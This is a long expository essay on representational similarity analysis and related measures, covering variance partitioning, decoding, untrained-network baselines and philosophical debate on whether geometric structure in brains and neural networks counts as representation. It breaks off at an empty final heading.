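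*Geometric Stability* (Raju 2026) measures how consistently a system's geometry appears across its units by splitting them into random halves, computing an RDM from each half and correlating the two. In one demonstration, a rotation lowered this correlation from 0.903 to almost zero while CKA stayed at 1.000. Raju chose the rotation for its effect, so the demonstration doesn't show how much real systems differ. A low correlation isn't necessarily a defect. DINOv2 was in the bottom quarter of 170 image models on five of six datasets, although its features transfer well to new tasks. How the geometry is distributed across units matters most when a later process, or an experimenter's electrode, reaches only some of them.

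### What can we infer from a score?

If two systems have a CKA of exactly 1 for a set of stimuli, and there is no noise, a linear readout of all the units in one system can extract anything that such a readout can extract from the other. But if shininess and shape are perfectly correlated in those stimuli, a readout can extract both from either system, and the score doesn't show which one each system encodes.

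How strongly a similarity score supports the conclusion that two systems encode the same features depends on how often systems that encode different features score as high. Suppose that with ordinary photographs, 90% of pairs that encode the same features score above 0.6, but so do 60% of pairs that encode different ones. If the prior probability that two systems encode the same features is 50%, a score above 0.6 raises it only to 60%. If only 5% of mismatched pairs scored that high with stimuli that separate the features, the same result would raise the probability to about 95%.

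A low similarity score is evidence that two systems differ in function only if duplicate units, unrelated variance and different ways of computing the same thing are unlikely to have produced it. Researchers can test for some of these causes by removing duplicate units or checking whether the systems still make the same errors on new stimuli.

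## How can rival explanations of a matching geometry be separated?

If the shiny things in a set of photographs are mostly round, a brain region that encodes only shape will match a model of shininess. A researcher who suspects this can build a second model based on shape and measure how much of the match each model accounts for. The usual tools are partial correlation and variance partitioning, and both depend heavily on the choice of stimuli.

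### Splitting the variance

In this kind of analysis, a model is an RDM that follows from a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that a region encodes shape, the model lists how much the shapes in each pair of stimuli differ. The researcher uses linear regression to predict the measured distances from the models' distances, then calculates the share of the variance that the prediction explains.

Suppose model A explains 20% on its own, model B explains 18%, and the two together explain 22%. A model's unique part is how much the joint figure falls when the researcher leaves out that model.

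- Unique to A: 22 − 18 = 4%
- Unique to B: 22 − 20 = 2%
- Shared: 20 + 18 − 22 = 16%

Almost three quarters of what the models explain together therefore cannot be attributed to either one alone. The region might encode A's feature, B's feature, both, or something else that varies with both. Collecting more data of the same kind would make the 16% estimate more precise but would not show how to divide it between the models.

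To find A's partial correlation with the data, the researcher uses B to predict both the measured distances and A's distances, then correlates what is left over in each. In this example, A's correlation with the data falls from 0.45 to 0.22, and B's from 0.42 to 0.16. Partial correlations leave out the shared part, so they don't measure how large it is.

*Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) uses the same subtractions for models that predict brain activity itself rather than distances. The shared part can be very large there too. *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026) compared brain activity during gameplay with models' activity under a reasoning prompt and an action prompt. Between 74% and 85% of the variance that the two prompts explained together was shared.

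### When unique variance misleads

A model can have a large unique part even if the region doesn't encode its feature. Suppose shape and size vary independently, and a region's distances depend only on shape. Model A's distances depend equally on shape and size, and model B's depend only on size. A alone explains 50% of the variance in the region's distances, and B alone explains none. Together they explain 100%, because the regression can subtract B from A, leaving only shape. B's unique part is therefore 50%, and the shared part is 50 + 0 − 100 = −50%.

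Statisticians call this suppression, and a negative shared part is a sign of it. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations aligned with* (2025), which partitions the variance in RDMs from visual cortex, warns that suppression can inflate estimates of unique variance. Researchers can prevent the problem in this example by allowing only positive weights, which reduces B's unique part to zero.

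Noise in one model can also inflate the variance attributed uniquely to its rival. Suppose a region's distances depend only on what people can do in each scene. A researcher measures this by asking a few people, and half the variance in the resulting model is noise. A second model, based on the objects in the scenes, has no noise and correlates at 0.7 with the true functional distances. The noisy function model alone explains 50% of the variance in the region's distances, the object model alone explains 49%, and together they explain 66%. The object model therefore uniquely explains 16%, although the region's distances don't depend on objects. With a perfect measure of function, that unique share would be zero.

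### Functions, objects or network features?

Many properties of real scenes are correlated. For example, forests are enclosed and full of vertical edges, while beaches are open and have a prominent horizon. Lescroart and colleagues found that spatial frequency, perceived distance and semantic category all explained the same variance in the brain's responses to scenes. In *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity* (2018), Groen, Greene and colleagues therefore tried to reduce these correlations before scanning participants.

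One study compared three models of scene categories. The first was based on people's labels for the actions possible in a scene, the second on their labels for its objects, and the third on a late layer of the image classifier AlexNet. The researchers drew 10,000 sets of 30 scene categories and measured how strongly the three models' representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs) correlated in each. They then kept drawing until they found a set with lower correlations than any of these. In that set, the correlations between models were only 0.23 to 0.26.

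Twenty people saw the scenes in a scanner while doing an unrelated task. On another day, they arranged the photographs on a screen by similarity. For each model, the table gives the variance that only it explained, as a percentage of the variance that all three models explained together. The two brain regions, the parahippocampal and occipital place areas, respond more to scenes than to faces.

| | Functions | Network | Objects |
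|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity judgments | 37.6 | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| Parahippocampal place area | 0.3 | 71.1 | 5.3 |
| Occipital place area | 2.6 | 68.9 | 2.3 |

The three models explained 50.3% of the variance in the judgments, so functions uniquely explained about 19% of the total. The brain data were much less reliable. RDMs from two sets of photographs, seen by different people, correlated at 0.73 for the judgments but only 0.26 for the parahippocampal area. The network's 71% is therefore probably a large share of a fairly small amount of explained variance.

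The function model best matched the judgments, so noise in it can't by itself explain why it matched brain activity so poorly. Noise might still favour the network, since its activity can be computed exactly while the other two models depend on people's labels. Lack of attention doesn't seem to explain the function model's poor match either. When eight people silently named the scenes in the scanner, the network's match with both regions increased, but the function model's did not.

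Distances in the parahippocampal area correlated with people's judgments. When Groen and colleagues added the judgments as a predictor of the brain data, the judgments and the network shared 25.7% of the explained variance, while the judgments and the functional model shared less than 1% that the network didn't also explain. A region can therefore match people's judgments, and those judgments can match a functional model, even when the region has almost no match of its own with that model.

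Selecting stimuli in this way also changes the size of the unique part found for a feature. In an earlier study of judgments about 311 scene categories, the network's unique part was 7.1%. When Groen and colleagues reanalysed those judgments using only their 30 categories, it rose to 28.0%. The people and the task were the same, so the difference came from the scenes. Decorrelated stimuli help show whether a feature makes a contribution of its own, but not how large that contribution is in ordinary scenes.

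### Features or categories?

Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and Mur (2016), in *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics*, asked whether the inferotemporal (IT) cortex arranges objects by their visible features or by their categories. They used 96 images, fMRI data from four people and similarity judgments from sixteen. Other people supplied the labels for a feature model and a category model. After the labels were checked and merged, the feature model had 120 dimensions, such as "eye", "circular" and "green", and the category model had 114, such as "face", "mammal" and "animal".

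In IT, both models explained some of the variance, neither significantly more than the other, and combining them didn't significantly improve the prediction. The variance they explained was therefore mostly shared. For the judgments, the category model came close to the noise ceiling and did significantly better than the feature model. Adding the feature model to it again didn't significantly improve the prediction.

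Jozwik and colleagues suggest that IT uses visual features that help distinguish categories. This is plausible, but a region that encoded categories directly, or one that encoded features without any role in categorisation, could produce the same shared variance. Mamak and Miłkowski cite the study as evidence that IT's structure comes from categories rather than features, which goes beyond the result.

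The result for judgments is clearer, but it may partly reflect how people approached the task. Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models in Explaining*, found that the category model predicted the judgments better than any layer of AlexNet or VGG-16. However, fifteen of the sixteen participants said they had arranged the images by category.

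### Does reweighting make a model fit anything?

Both studies estimate the weight of each dimension from the data. If dissimilarity is measured as squared straight-line distance, a model's RDM is the sum of one RDM per dimension, and multiplying a dimension by w multiplies its contribution by w². A regression with non-negative coefficients can therefore estimate the weights from the RDMs.

A model with many adjustable weights can fit noise. In the 2016 study, Jozwik and colleagues estimated the weights from 88 images and used them to predict the distances among the other eight. Holding out whole images matters because a new pair of old images is not really new to the fitted model. A more flexible method, which gives every voxel its own weight for every dimension, needs further restrictions because, with over 100 dimensions and only 96 images, it could fit the responses perfectly and still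 predict new ones badly.

Testing on new images guards against chance matches, but reweighting also changes the hypothesis. If the weights are free to vary, a model in which size counts for more than colour and a rival in which colour counts for more become a single model that can fit either result. If a network matches a brain region only after reweighting, the network contains features that could produce the region's geometry, but its own geometry may be quite different.

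Researchers often add a penalty for large weights, which favours solutions that spread the weight over many features. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, in *Representational models*, argue that the penalty is part of the hypothesis, because it amounts to an assumption about how strongly the region encodes each feature. Two researchers who use the same features with different penalties are therefore testing different hypotheses.

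Every method of comparison involves these choices. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) simulated responses from known models and tested whether regression, RSA and a related method called pattern component modelling could identify the model that generated them. None was the most accurate in every simulation. Replacing correlated features with their principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of those features, was not a reliable solution.

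### Stimuli on which models disagree

Researchers can also create stimuli instead of selecting them. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposes synthesising images that two networks classify differently. If one network classifies an image as a 3 and the other as a 7, a person's answer must count against at least one of them, and it counts against both if she sees an 8. An image designed to fool just one network doesn't guarantee that the two will disagree, because it may fool the other in the same way.

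The same idea works for distances. A researcher could look for stimuli X, Y and Z where model A places X closer to Y and model B places X closer to Z. Unless X is equally far from Y and Z in the brain region, the measured distances will contradict one of the models. Each such triple helps decide between A and B, unlike most of the explained variance in the 22% example.

Synthetic images may be unlike anything the system normally responds to, so the model that does best on them might do worse on ordinary photographs. Some features are also hard to separate with any images. A model of which animals have hearts and a model of which have kidneys would have the same RDM for almost any set of animal photographs.

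### Untrained networks as a baseline

A trained network could match a brain because of the stimuli and the network's architecture rather than its training. An untrained network with the same architecture and random weights provides a baseline. Only the extent to which the trained network matches the brain better than this baseline is evidence about what the network learned.

Comparisons between trained and untrained networks can depend heavily on how researchers prepare the data. Several studies had found that untrained networks match V1, the first visual area of the cortex, at least as well as trained ones. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation*, Leutenegger (2026) re-examined an earlier result of this kind by the same author. Of 28 representational similarity analyses of data from three people, 5 favoured the untrained network, 9 favoured the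 trained one and 14 were inconclusive.

The untrained network's advantage appeared when the analysis did not remove each voxel's average response. All the brain patterns then share a profile, and the correlation distances between them depend mostly on how strongly each image activates V1, which follows the image's contrast. In a second dataset, from eight people, leaving the profile in gave the untrained network a lead of 0.116. Removing the effect of response strength from both RDMs changed the lead to −0.009.

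When Leutenegger used regression to predict V1's activity, the trained network did better than the untrained one in both datasets, but a simple model of brightness and contrast did better than either network. Untrained networks are therefore not a sufficient baseline, and researchers should also test simple image properties.

### Language models trained on stories and code

In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) used untrained networks as a baseline for language. Models trained on computer code can partly predict brain responses to English sentences, perhaps because code teaches them abstract structure that language also has. If that explanation is right, models trained on more abstract programming languages should match the brain better.

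Parra trained 25 small language models with the same architecture, five on each of five bodies of text: simple English stories, Python, C functions, and the same functions in assembly language and in machine code. The brain data came from six people who read 243 sentences in a scanner.

The story models' RDMs reached a rank correlation of 0.14 with the brain's, while no type of code model exceeded 0.07, about the same as untrained models. The expected order of Python, C, assembly and machine code never appeared when Parra used the models to predict brain activity. The results therefore favour training on English over abstract structure as the explanation, although 0.14 is a weak correlation.

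A few high-variance directions in activation space could still account for the match. One might, for instance, track a sentence's position in its passage. To test this, Parra removed each model's leading principal components, the directions along which its patterns vary most, and recalculated the RDMs. The table gives the average of the models' best scores before and after removing three components.

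| Trained on | None removed | Three removed | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.075 | 0.042 | 44% |
| Python | 0.049 | 0.030 | 39% |
| C | 0.047 | 0.029 | 38% |
| Assembly | 0.048 | 0.023 | 52% |
| Machine code | 0.048 | 0.024 | 50% |
| Nothing | 0.042 | 0.026 | 38% |

The story models stayed ahead, so the three largest components don't explain their whole advantage. But their score fell by 44%, and their lead over the next best models fell from 0.026 to 0.012. The first column is also much lower than the original 0.14, because Parra subtracted each unit's average activity before removing any components. That step lowered the score more than removing the three components did. A lower score doesn't prove that the lost part of the match was an artefact, since the largest components may carry content too.

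The story models' advantage in RSA was also limited to these 243 sentences. The machine-code models scored slightly higher than the story models on a set of 384 sentences (0.096 against 0.090), and much higher on recordings made as people read word by word (0.29 against 0.20). The machine-code models had learned no English and their patterns varied along only about three directions, so their matches probably reflect something simple, such as a word's position in its sentence.

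Another control tested whether familiar words explain the story models' success at predicting brain activity. Parra replaced every content word in the stories with a made-up word and trained new models on the altered stories. These models predicted the brain data about as well as models trained on the original stories (0.115 against 0.107), so the models don't need to have seen the original words. It remains unclear which of the other differences between stories and code matters. The amount of repetition in training also varied, from covering about a third of the assembly text to making nearly seven passes through the Python files.

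### What does a winning model leave open?

Variance partitioning compares only the models that researchers thought to include. For the networks that classified photographs by a single planted pixel, it would attribute the match to a model of categories unless the analysis also included the pixel's position. In a more realistic case, Groen and colleagues found regions outside the scene areas that matched the function model even after they controlled for objects and network features. But most of the scenes that stood out in those regions showed people doing things, so the regions may respond to bodies or movement rather than to what a scene is for.

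The best-fitting model can also be too vague to identify a feature. "Network features" fit best in the scene areas, but middle layers of similar networks matched the occipital area at least as well as late ones, and training a network on places instead of objects made little difference. *Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior* likewise found that intermediate layers best explained the variance that brain responses shared with people's reaction times. The best-fitting layer narrows down how complex the relevant features are, but it doesn't identify them.

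Even a precise model that fits best describes only how the region's patterns are arranged. If the function model had fit best in the parahippocampal area, we would know that scenes with similar uses evoke similar patterns there, but not that the patterns represent those uses. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte accept that calling a pattern a representation also requires evidence that other brain regions use the information, and that methods that only observe activity can't provide this evidence.

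## Does structure that a researcher can detect represent anything for the system?

Even before RSA existed, researchers who used decoding had to distinguish information that is present in a brain region from information that the brain uses. In decoding, a researcher trains a classifier on patterns of brain activity to predict, for example, what a person is looking at. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, use the name "decoder's dictum" for the claim that if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, that is strong evidence about what the patterns represent. They find the dictum throughout cognitive neuroscience and argue that it is false.

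### Chairs in a face region

In one of the best-known decoding studies, *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (2001), Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues scanned six people as they looked at faces, cats, five kinds of man-made object and nonsense pictures. They split each person's data into odd and even runs, then compared categories two at a time, so guessing would be right half the time. They counted chairs as correctly identified, for example, if the even-run pattern for chairs correlated better with the odd-run pattern for chairs than with the pattern for shoes.

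| Voxels in ventral temporal cortex | Correct |
|---|---|
| All those whose response varied with category | 96% |
| The same, without those that responded most to either category in the comparison | 94% |
| Only those that responded most to small man-made objects | 94% |
| Only those that responded most to houses | 93% |
| Only those that responded most to cats | 85% |
| Only those that responded most to faces | 83% |

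Within the face-selective voxels, accuracy was above chance for every category except shoes. Haxby and colleagues concluded that such regions belong to a wider representation of all objects rather than being dedicated to one category. They also ruled out the possibility that the match depends on features peculiar to photographs, because in earlier data, patterns for photographs matched patterns for line drawings of the same category 96% of the time.

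Roskies (2021) points out in *Representational similarity analysis in neuroimaging* that the result shows only that the face region contains information about other objects, not that the brain uses this information when someone looks at a chair.

A researcher can detect structure in a region's activity that the next stage of processing cannot use. Suppose a face region has two units, and the next stage receives only the sum of their activities. A face evokes (0.9, 0.9), a chair (0.3, 0.1) and a shoe (0.1, 0.3). A classifier can distinguish chairs from shoes perfectly by subtracting the second activity from the first. But the next stage receives 0.4 in both cases, so nothing it does can depend on whether the object was a chair or a shoe.

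### Is a linear classifier a good stand-in for the brain?

Defenders of the dictum don't count every classifier's success as evidence of representation. The signals leaving the retina contain all the visual information available to the brain, so a flexible enough classifier could in principle decode faces from them, but few people would say that the retina represents faces. Researchers therefore prefer linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of activities with a threshold. A single neuron could do roughly the same with its inputs, so the brain could presumably extract whatever a linear classifier can.

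Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are also "informationally greedy". Training finds any weighted sum that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain computes that sum.

Neuroscientists already know a good deal about V1, where columns of cells respond to lines of particular orientations. The columns are about 2 mm across in humans, and fMRI voxels are usually larger than that, so the differences between columns should mostly average out. Yet classifiers decode orientation from V1 quite well, and researchers disagree about why. The voxels may sample the columns unevenly, or the classifier may use a large-scale bias in V1's map of the visual field or responses to the edges of the stimulus.

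Motion is a clearer case. One group decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. Yet most cells in V5/MT+ respond selectively to direction, while fewer than half of V1 cells are sensitive to motion. Decoding can also fail where the information is present. In some face-responsive areas of monkey cortex, individual cells carry strong information about whose face the animal sees, but researchers could not decode it from fMRI.

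The orientation case alone does little to undermine the dictum, because V1 does represent orientation and the dictum gives the right answer. The motion figures undermine it more, because they show that decoding accuracy can depend heavily on how cells are arranged within voxels, which has little to do with what the cells represent.

A better test is whether decoding predicts behaviour. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) used this test in a task where people had to distinguish shapes. They could decode a shape's category from the lateral occipital cortex when people answered correctly but not when people made mistakes. In early visual areas, decoding worked about equally well in both cases. This suggests that only the lateral occipital information affects people's answers.

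Ritchie and colleagues think even this is not enough, because a region can carry information that correlates with what the brain uses even if the brain gets its information elsewhere. For example, a phone on a car's dashboard might use GPS to show the car's speed. Its readings would predict when the driver brakes almost as well as the speedometer's, even if she never looked at the phone.

### Living or small?

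Even if the brain uses a pattern, decoding may not reveal what the pattern represents. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, imagine a neuroscientist who trains a classifier to separate brain responses to living and non-living things. She dies, and a colleague finds the scans and the pictures but not the labels. The colleague notices that the pictures show either small or large things, and trains a classifier on that distinction. This classifier works just as well, because all the living things happened to be small and all the non-living things large.

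This is the problem of confounds again, and a further experiment with large animals and small tools would resolve this case. Gessell and colleagues agree, but add that some other category might still coincide with the new labels.

Their more distinctive point is that representations can be inaccurate, so a method that identifies them should help us recognise when they are. Suppose the classifier groups the response to a cow with the responses to non-living things. If the patterns represent whether something is alive, the brain has apparently made a mistake. If they represent size, there may be no mistake, since a cow is large. The error may also lie in the classifier rather than the brain.

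Analysing the trials that people get wrong would help, as it did in the shape experiment. Gessell and colleagues doubt that it would help much, because people also make mistakes when they are tired or press the wrong button. That calls for a carefully designed task, but it doesn't justify ignoring behaviour. For example, someone deciding whether things will fit in a box will make different mistakes if she misjudges their size than if she misjudges whether they are alive.

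Another problem is that a classifier has to put everything into the categories it learned. If friendliness best separates dogs from cats, a classifier trained on them may confidently label a friendly-looking teddy bear a dog. Its classification of a rabbit that is equally friendly and aloof will be uncertain, although rabbits are much more like dogs and cats than teddy bears are. In a memory experiment, an uncertain classification could therefore mean that the participant recalled both items or neither.

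### Does RSA avoid these problems?

RSA can distinguish activity patterns that a classifier treats as the same. Suppose one unit in a region varies with friendliness and another with whether something is alive. A cat evokes (−1, 1), a dog (1, 1), a rabbit (0, 1) and a neutral-looking teddy bear (0, −1). A classifier that uses only the first unit gives the same uncertain answer for the rabbit and the teddy bear. The representational dissimilarity matrix distinguishes them, because the rabbit is 1 away from both the cat and the dog, while the teddy bear is 2.24 away from each.

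This is part of a more general argument for RSA. A classifier needs only some difference between conditions, but an RDM records how all the conditions are related, and researchers can compare those relations with behaviour in detail. Ritchie and colleagues themselves think this is a promising approach. Besides similarity judgments, they cite experiments on how quickly people categorise objects. The further an object's activity pattern was from the boundary between two categories in activation space, the faster people responded. Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, predicts this, because stronger evidence should allow faster decisions. Ritchie and colleagues argue that the information in a brain region that shows this effect is probably in a format that the brain can use, since the format predicts what people do. They don't claim that these results are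 enough to establish what the region represents.

They are right to be cautious, because their own objection to behavioural evidence applies here too. The phone's readings have the same spacing as the speedometer's, so they would also predict how hard the driver brakes. In the face region with two units, the chair and the shoe are 0.28 apart, and that distance appears in the RDM even though the next stage can't detect it. RSA also can't distinguish representing living things from representing small things if the two categories coincide in a set of pictures, because a model based on life and a model based on size then have the same RDM.

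RSA therefore gives a richer description of what is present, but it doesn't show that later regions use it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) include such use in their definition of neural representation.

### Proxy vehicles and provisional representations

Roskies accepts much of this criticism but still thinks RSA is informative about representation. She distinguishes two questions that an RSA study of fMRI data leaves open.

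One question is what the vehicles are. A voxel's value measures blood flow in a small block of tissue, and no neuron responds to that value. The real vehicles are presumably populations of neurons inside the voxels. Roskies calls the voxel patterns proxy vehicles because they indicate where the real vehicles are without identifying them. Human fMRI data and recordings from monkey cells show similar geometries, which gives some reason to trust the proxies.

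RSA also leaves open whether later processes use the structure it detects. Roskies regards this as the more serious gap, since RSA doesn't provide even a proxy for use. She therefore calls these structures provisional representations. They have many of the features we expect of representations, but researchers still have to show that the brain uses them.

Roskies argues that RSA can nevertheless help make sense of error. Suppose a region arranges animals by how predatory they are, and one person's pattern for a mouse falls among those for lions and bears. If the mouse is in its normal place at other stages of visual processing, we could say that this region misrepresents the mouse as dangerous. Roskies notes that this assumes a readout that is sensitive to the geometry. Without one, the misplaced pattern is only unusual. If the person also backs away from the mouse, the case for an error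 is much stronger.

Roskies also compares RSA with Shepard's mental rotation experiments, which psychologists readily treat as evidence of representation even though the experiments identify no vehicles. The comparison is fair with respect to vehicles, but reaction times are better evidence of use because they measure something the system does. A reaction time depends on whatever process produced the response, while an RDM may describe activity that had no part in producing it.

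In artificial networks, researchers can record the units themselves, so they don't need proxy vehicles. They still have to find out whether the network uses the structure they detect, but as Roskies points out, it is much easier to test causes in a network than in a brain.

### Correspondences that the system has to check

Mamak and Miłkowski describe the same gap by distinguishing two correspondences in an RSA study. One is between the objects and the activity patterns they evoke, and the other is between two geometries. RSA directly measures only the second.

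On their account, both correspondences carry information, but neither amounts to content by itself, much as Goodman held that resemblance is not enough for representation. They also require that later processes use the correspondence and that the system can detect errors. They recommend that researchers who suspect a representation look for the mechanism that detects errors.

They also emphasise that different processes can use the same activity in different ways. The same pattern in visual cortex might inform one process about an object's shape and another about its motion. If so, there is no single answer to what the pattern's geometry represents. A system can also discover that something is wrong by comparing the results of such processes, as when a stick in water looks bent but feels straight.

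Critics object that the patterns found with RSA may be by-products that the brain does not use. Mamak and Miłkowski call this objection premature because meaningful categories appear repeatedly across studies, and they think it would be a strange coincidence if the brain made no use of them. But this repetition shows only that the structure is real. Similar objects tend to cause similar activity at many stages of processing, including some that have no effect on a given decision, so we would expect to find the structure in more places than the brain uses it.

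Their requirement of error detection is also stricter than requiring use. An image classifier that makes a single pass from input to output may use its geometry to choose a label, but after training it usually has nothing to check that label against. On their view, its states would probably have no content. Someone who thinks a simple thermostat represents temperature will find this too demanding, but both sides can agree that a similarity score alone doesn't establish use.

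### Identical activations, different readouts

RSA and CKA calculate their scores only from the tables of activations that two systems produce for the same stimuli. If the tables are identical, the score is the same as when a system is compared with itself, whatever each system then does with its activations.

Suppose two controllers have the same pair of units, one that varies with temperature and one that varies with brightness. One controller uses only the temperature unit to run a heater, and the other uses only the brightness unit to move the blinds. Their CKA is 1, but changes in brightness don't affect the heater.

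Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proves a related result about learning, for tasks that share a network up to its output layer. When the network learns from an example, the change to its output weights depends on two things. One is the activation vector a. The other is the error vector e, which is the network's predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. The similarity between the changes for two examples, measured as a dot product, is

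(a · a′)(e · e′).

Suppose one task is to tell cats from dogs, using outputs 1 and 2, and another is to tell indoor from outdoor scenes, using outputs 3 and 4. The network sees the same photograph in both tasks, so a and a′ are identical. If it gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and the correct answers are "cat" and "indoors", the errors are (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −0.5, 0.5). Their dot product is zero, so the two changes are orthogonal. A measure that uses only activations can't detect this, because it would give the same score if both tasks were about cats and dogs.

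Sweeney also tested how much this matters in practice by trying to choose which of several tasks would best prepare a language model for a new one. When the prompts produced identical activations and differed only in the words for the answers, Sweeney chose the best task 20% of the time using activation-based measures, which is no better than chance. Using a measure that also included the errors raised this to 66.7%. With more natural differences among 100 kinds of text, activation-based measures were competitive. The proof shows that activations can be uninformative about what a network will learn, but not that they usually are.

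The proof also concerns changes to weights rather than content. On a purely causal theory, the activations in the two tasks could have the same content, since the same photographs cause them. The readout matters only on theories that make content depend on use, such as O'Brien and Opie's. On those theories, even a perfect similarity score is incomplete evidence of content, because it doesn't measure the readout.

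### Changing the geometry

Gessell and colleagues think that strong evidence of neural representation will probably require interventions, such as stimulating cells directly. In an artificial network, a researcher can change an activation pattern without changing the weights applied to it, then check whether the output changes as expected if the pattern has the proposed content.

Suppose a robot's network represents small, medium and large boxes with the activities (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) in two units. A graded readout opens the gripper by 10 cm plus 5 cm for each unit of the first activity. A categorical readout rounds the first activity to 0, 1 or 2 and opens the gripper by 10, 15 or 20 cm. The table shows what happens when the robot sees a medium box and a researcher changes the activities.

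| Change | New state for medium | Distance to small | Distance to large | Opening, graded readout | Opening, categorical readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 15 cm | 15 cm |
| Move medium towards large | (1.4, 0) | 1.4 | 0.6 | 17 cm | 15 cm |
| Move medium sideways | (1, 0.4) | 1.08 | 1.08 | 15 cm | 15 cm |
| Turn all three states by 90° | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 10 cm | 10 cm |

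If distance represents relative size, moving the medium state towards the large one should make the robot treat the box as somewhat larger. It does with the graded readout but not with the categorical one. The sideways move also changes the distances but affects neither readout. Rotating all the states ruins the robot's grip but leaves every distance the same, so the CKA between the rotated and original states is still 1.

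The researcher has to predict which changes to a network's states will affect its behaviour, and in which direction, and compare them with changes of the same size that shouldn't affect it. Showing only that disturbing the states disturbs the behaviour is not enough.

Some of the experiments described earlier meet part of this standard. When Zhou and colleagues moved a rotated state from an English model into a German one, the German model usually gave the capital from the English sentence. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse a network's answer about one feature by shifting its activity, without affecting its answer about another. These results are good evidence that the networks use the position of a state, but they don't show that the networks use the distances between states, because each experiment changed one state at a time and checked whether one answer became another. A better test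 would use intermediate positions. If a network treats a state halfway between "small" and "large" as a medium-sized box, it is using more than the identity of the two clusters.

Muttenthaler and colleagues changed the distances between representations in vision models by training the models on people's similarity judgments. If a network uses these distances to generalise, moving related things closer together should help it learn a category from very few examples. With one labelled photograph per category, the change helped in 32 of 40 cases.

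Most of the changes in behaviour were therefore in the direction that a structural account predicts. But the training altered the models' weights, so it changed more than the distances. A useful control would be to train the same models on judgments shuffled among the images. This would also rearrange the distances, but without making them a better guide to which things are alike. If accuracy still rose, the human-like distances would not be the explanation.

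### What would count as use in a language model?

Language models raise a further difficulty because many of them only receive and produce text. In *Can Structural Correspondences Ground Real World Representational Content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the philosopher Iwan Williams argues that a correspondence between a model's states and things in the world is not enough for the states to represent those things. The correspondence could ground such representation if the model exploits it in a way that explains the model's success at a task, but a model confined to text doesn't seem to engage in the right sort of task.

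Suppose a model's states for French cities are arranged like the cities on a map. If the model's only task is to predict the next word, it succeeds when its prediction matches what someone wrote. If many writers wrongly believed that Lyon is south of Marseille, the model would do better by reproducing the mistake. Its success would then depend on how well its states match what people write, and matching the actual cities would help only where the writers were right.

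The task is different if the model plans a delivery route and a van drives it, because success then depends on the cities rather than the words. The plan works only if the cities are where the model's states place them, and a mistake that every writer shares would still send the van the wrong way. A model that outputs only text can therefore still have tasks that depend on the world.

To test whether the model relies on the correspondence for that task, a researcher could shift the state for Lyon towards the states for cities further south, without changing the prompt or the weights, and ask for the route again. If the model uses the arrangement as a map, it should plan as though Lyon were further south, visiting it later on a journey from Paris to the coast and allowing more time to reach it. If the route stays the same, or changes in ways unrelated to the direction of the shift, the model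 probably does not use that map to plan routes.

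## Can representational geometry explain behaviour without content?

If shifting a language model's state for Lyon changes the delivery route the model plans, the arrangement of its states helps explain its behaviour. But the explanation might not need to mention that the states represent cities. It could describe only the distances among the states and the process that acts on them. Some philosophers think neuroscience never needs more than this kind of description.

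### What geometry explains

A linear readout compares a weighted sum of activities with a threshold. Two groups of patterns are linearly separable if such a readout can put one group above the threshold and the other below it. Suppose one unit responds to a mouse, a cat and a horse with activities of 1, 2 and 3. A linear readout of this unit can separate the mouse or the horse from the other two animals, but not the cat, because the cat's activity lies between theirs. If a second unit that responds only to cats is added, a linear readout of both units can separate any one of the three from the others. The geometry therefore explains why a linear readout of the first unit alone cannot be trained to open a door only for cats.

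Geometry also limits how many distinctions a readout can make. In 1965, Thomas Cover calculated the number of ways a linear readout can split a set of patterns into two groups. If the patterns have no special arrangement, the limit is about two patterns per unit. With 100 units, a readout can achieve almost every split of 150 patterns, half the splits of 202, and about 0.1% of the splits of 250.

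A real object evokes many patterns because it looks different from different angles and distances. Neuroscientists call the set of patterns for one object its manifold. A readout that recognises the object must put the whole manifold on the correct side of the threshold. Manifold capacity is the largest number of manifolds per unit that a linear readout can usually split into two arbitrary groups.

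For example, suppose a layer has 90 units, and each of 60 objects evokes patterns along a very long straight line in a random direction. The readout's total must stay constant along each line, because otherwise the line would cross the threshold. This condition uses up 60 of the 90 dimensions, one for each line. In the remaining 30 dimensions each line is a single point, and the readout can separate about 60 points in 30 dimensions. The capacity is therefore 60/90, or about 0.67 objects per unit, compared with 2 when each object evokes a single pattern. If each object varied widely in five independent ways, the same 90 units could separate only about 16 objects. As the manifolds shrink, the capacity rises towards 2.

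Compact manifolds also make it easier to generalise. Suppose a unit's activity ranges from 0 to 2 for cats and from 3 to 5 for dogs, and a learner sees one of each and puts its threshold halfway between them. If the two activities are 0 and 3, the threshold will be 1.5 and the learner will mistake some cats for dogs. If dogs ranged from 8 to 10 instead, the threshold would always fall between 4 and 6, and the learner would never make a mistake.

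This fits the results of Muttenthaler and colleagues, whose training moved related things closer together and usually helped vision models learn a category from one photograph. Learning is easier because each category is compact compared with its distance from the others. CKA doesn't measure this directly, which may partly explain why Shkolnikov found no relation between the CKA of two image models and the difference in their accuracy.

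The neuroscientists James DiCarlo and David Cox proposed that people recognise objects because each stage of the visual system untangles the manifolds further. But in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, Grujičić reports that some researchers treat manifolds only as a convenient summary of activity, while others think the brain computes with them.

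### Content as a gloss

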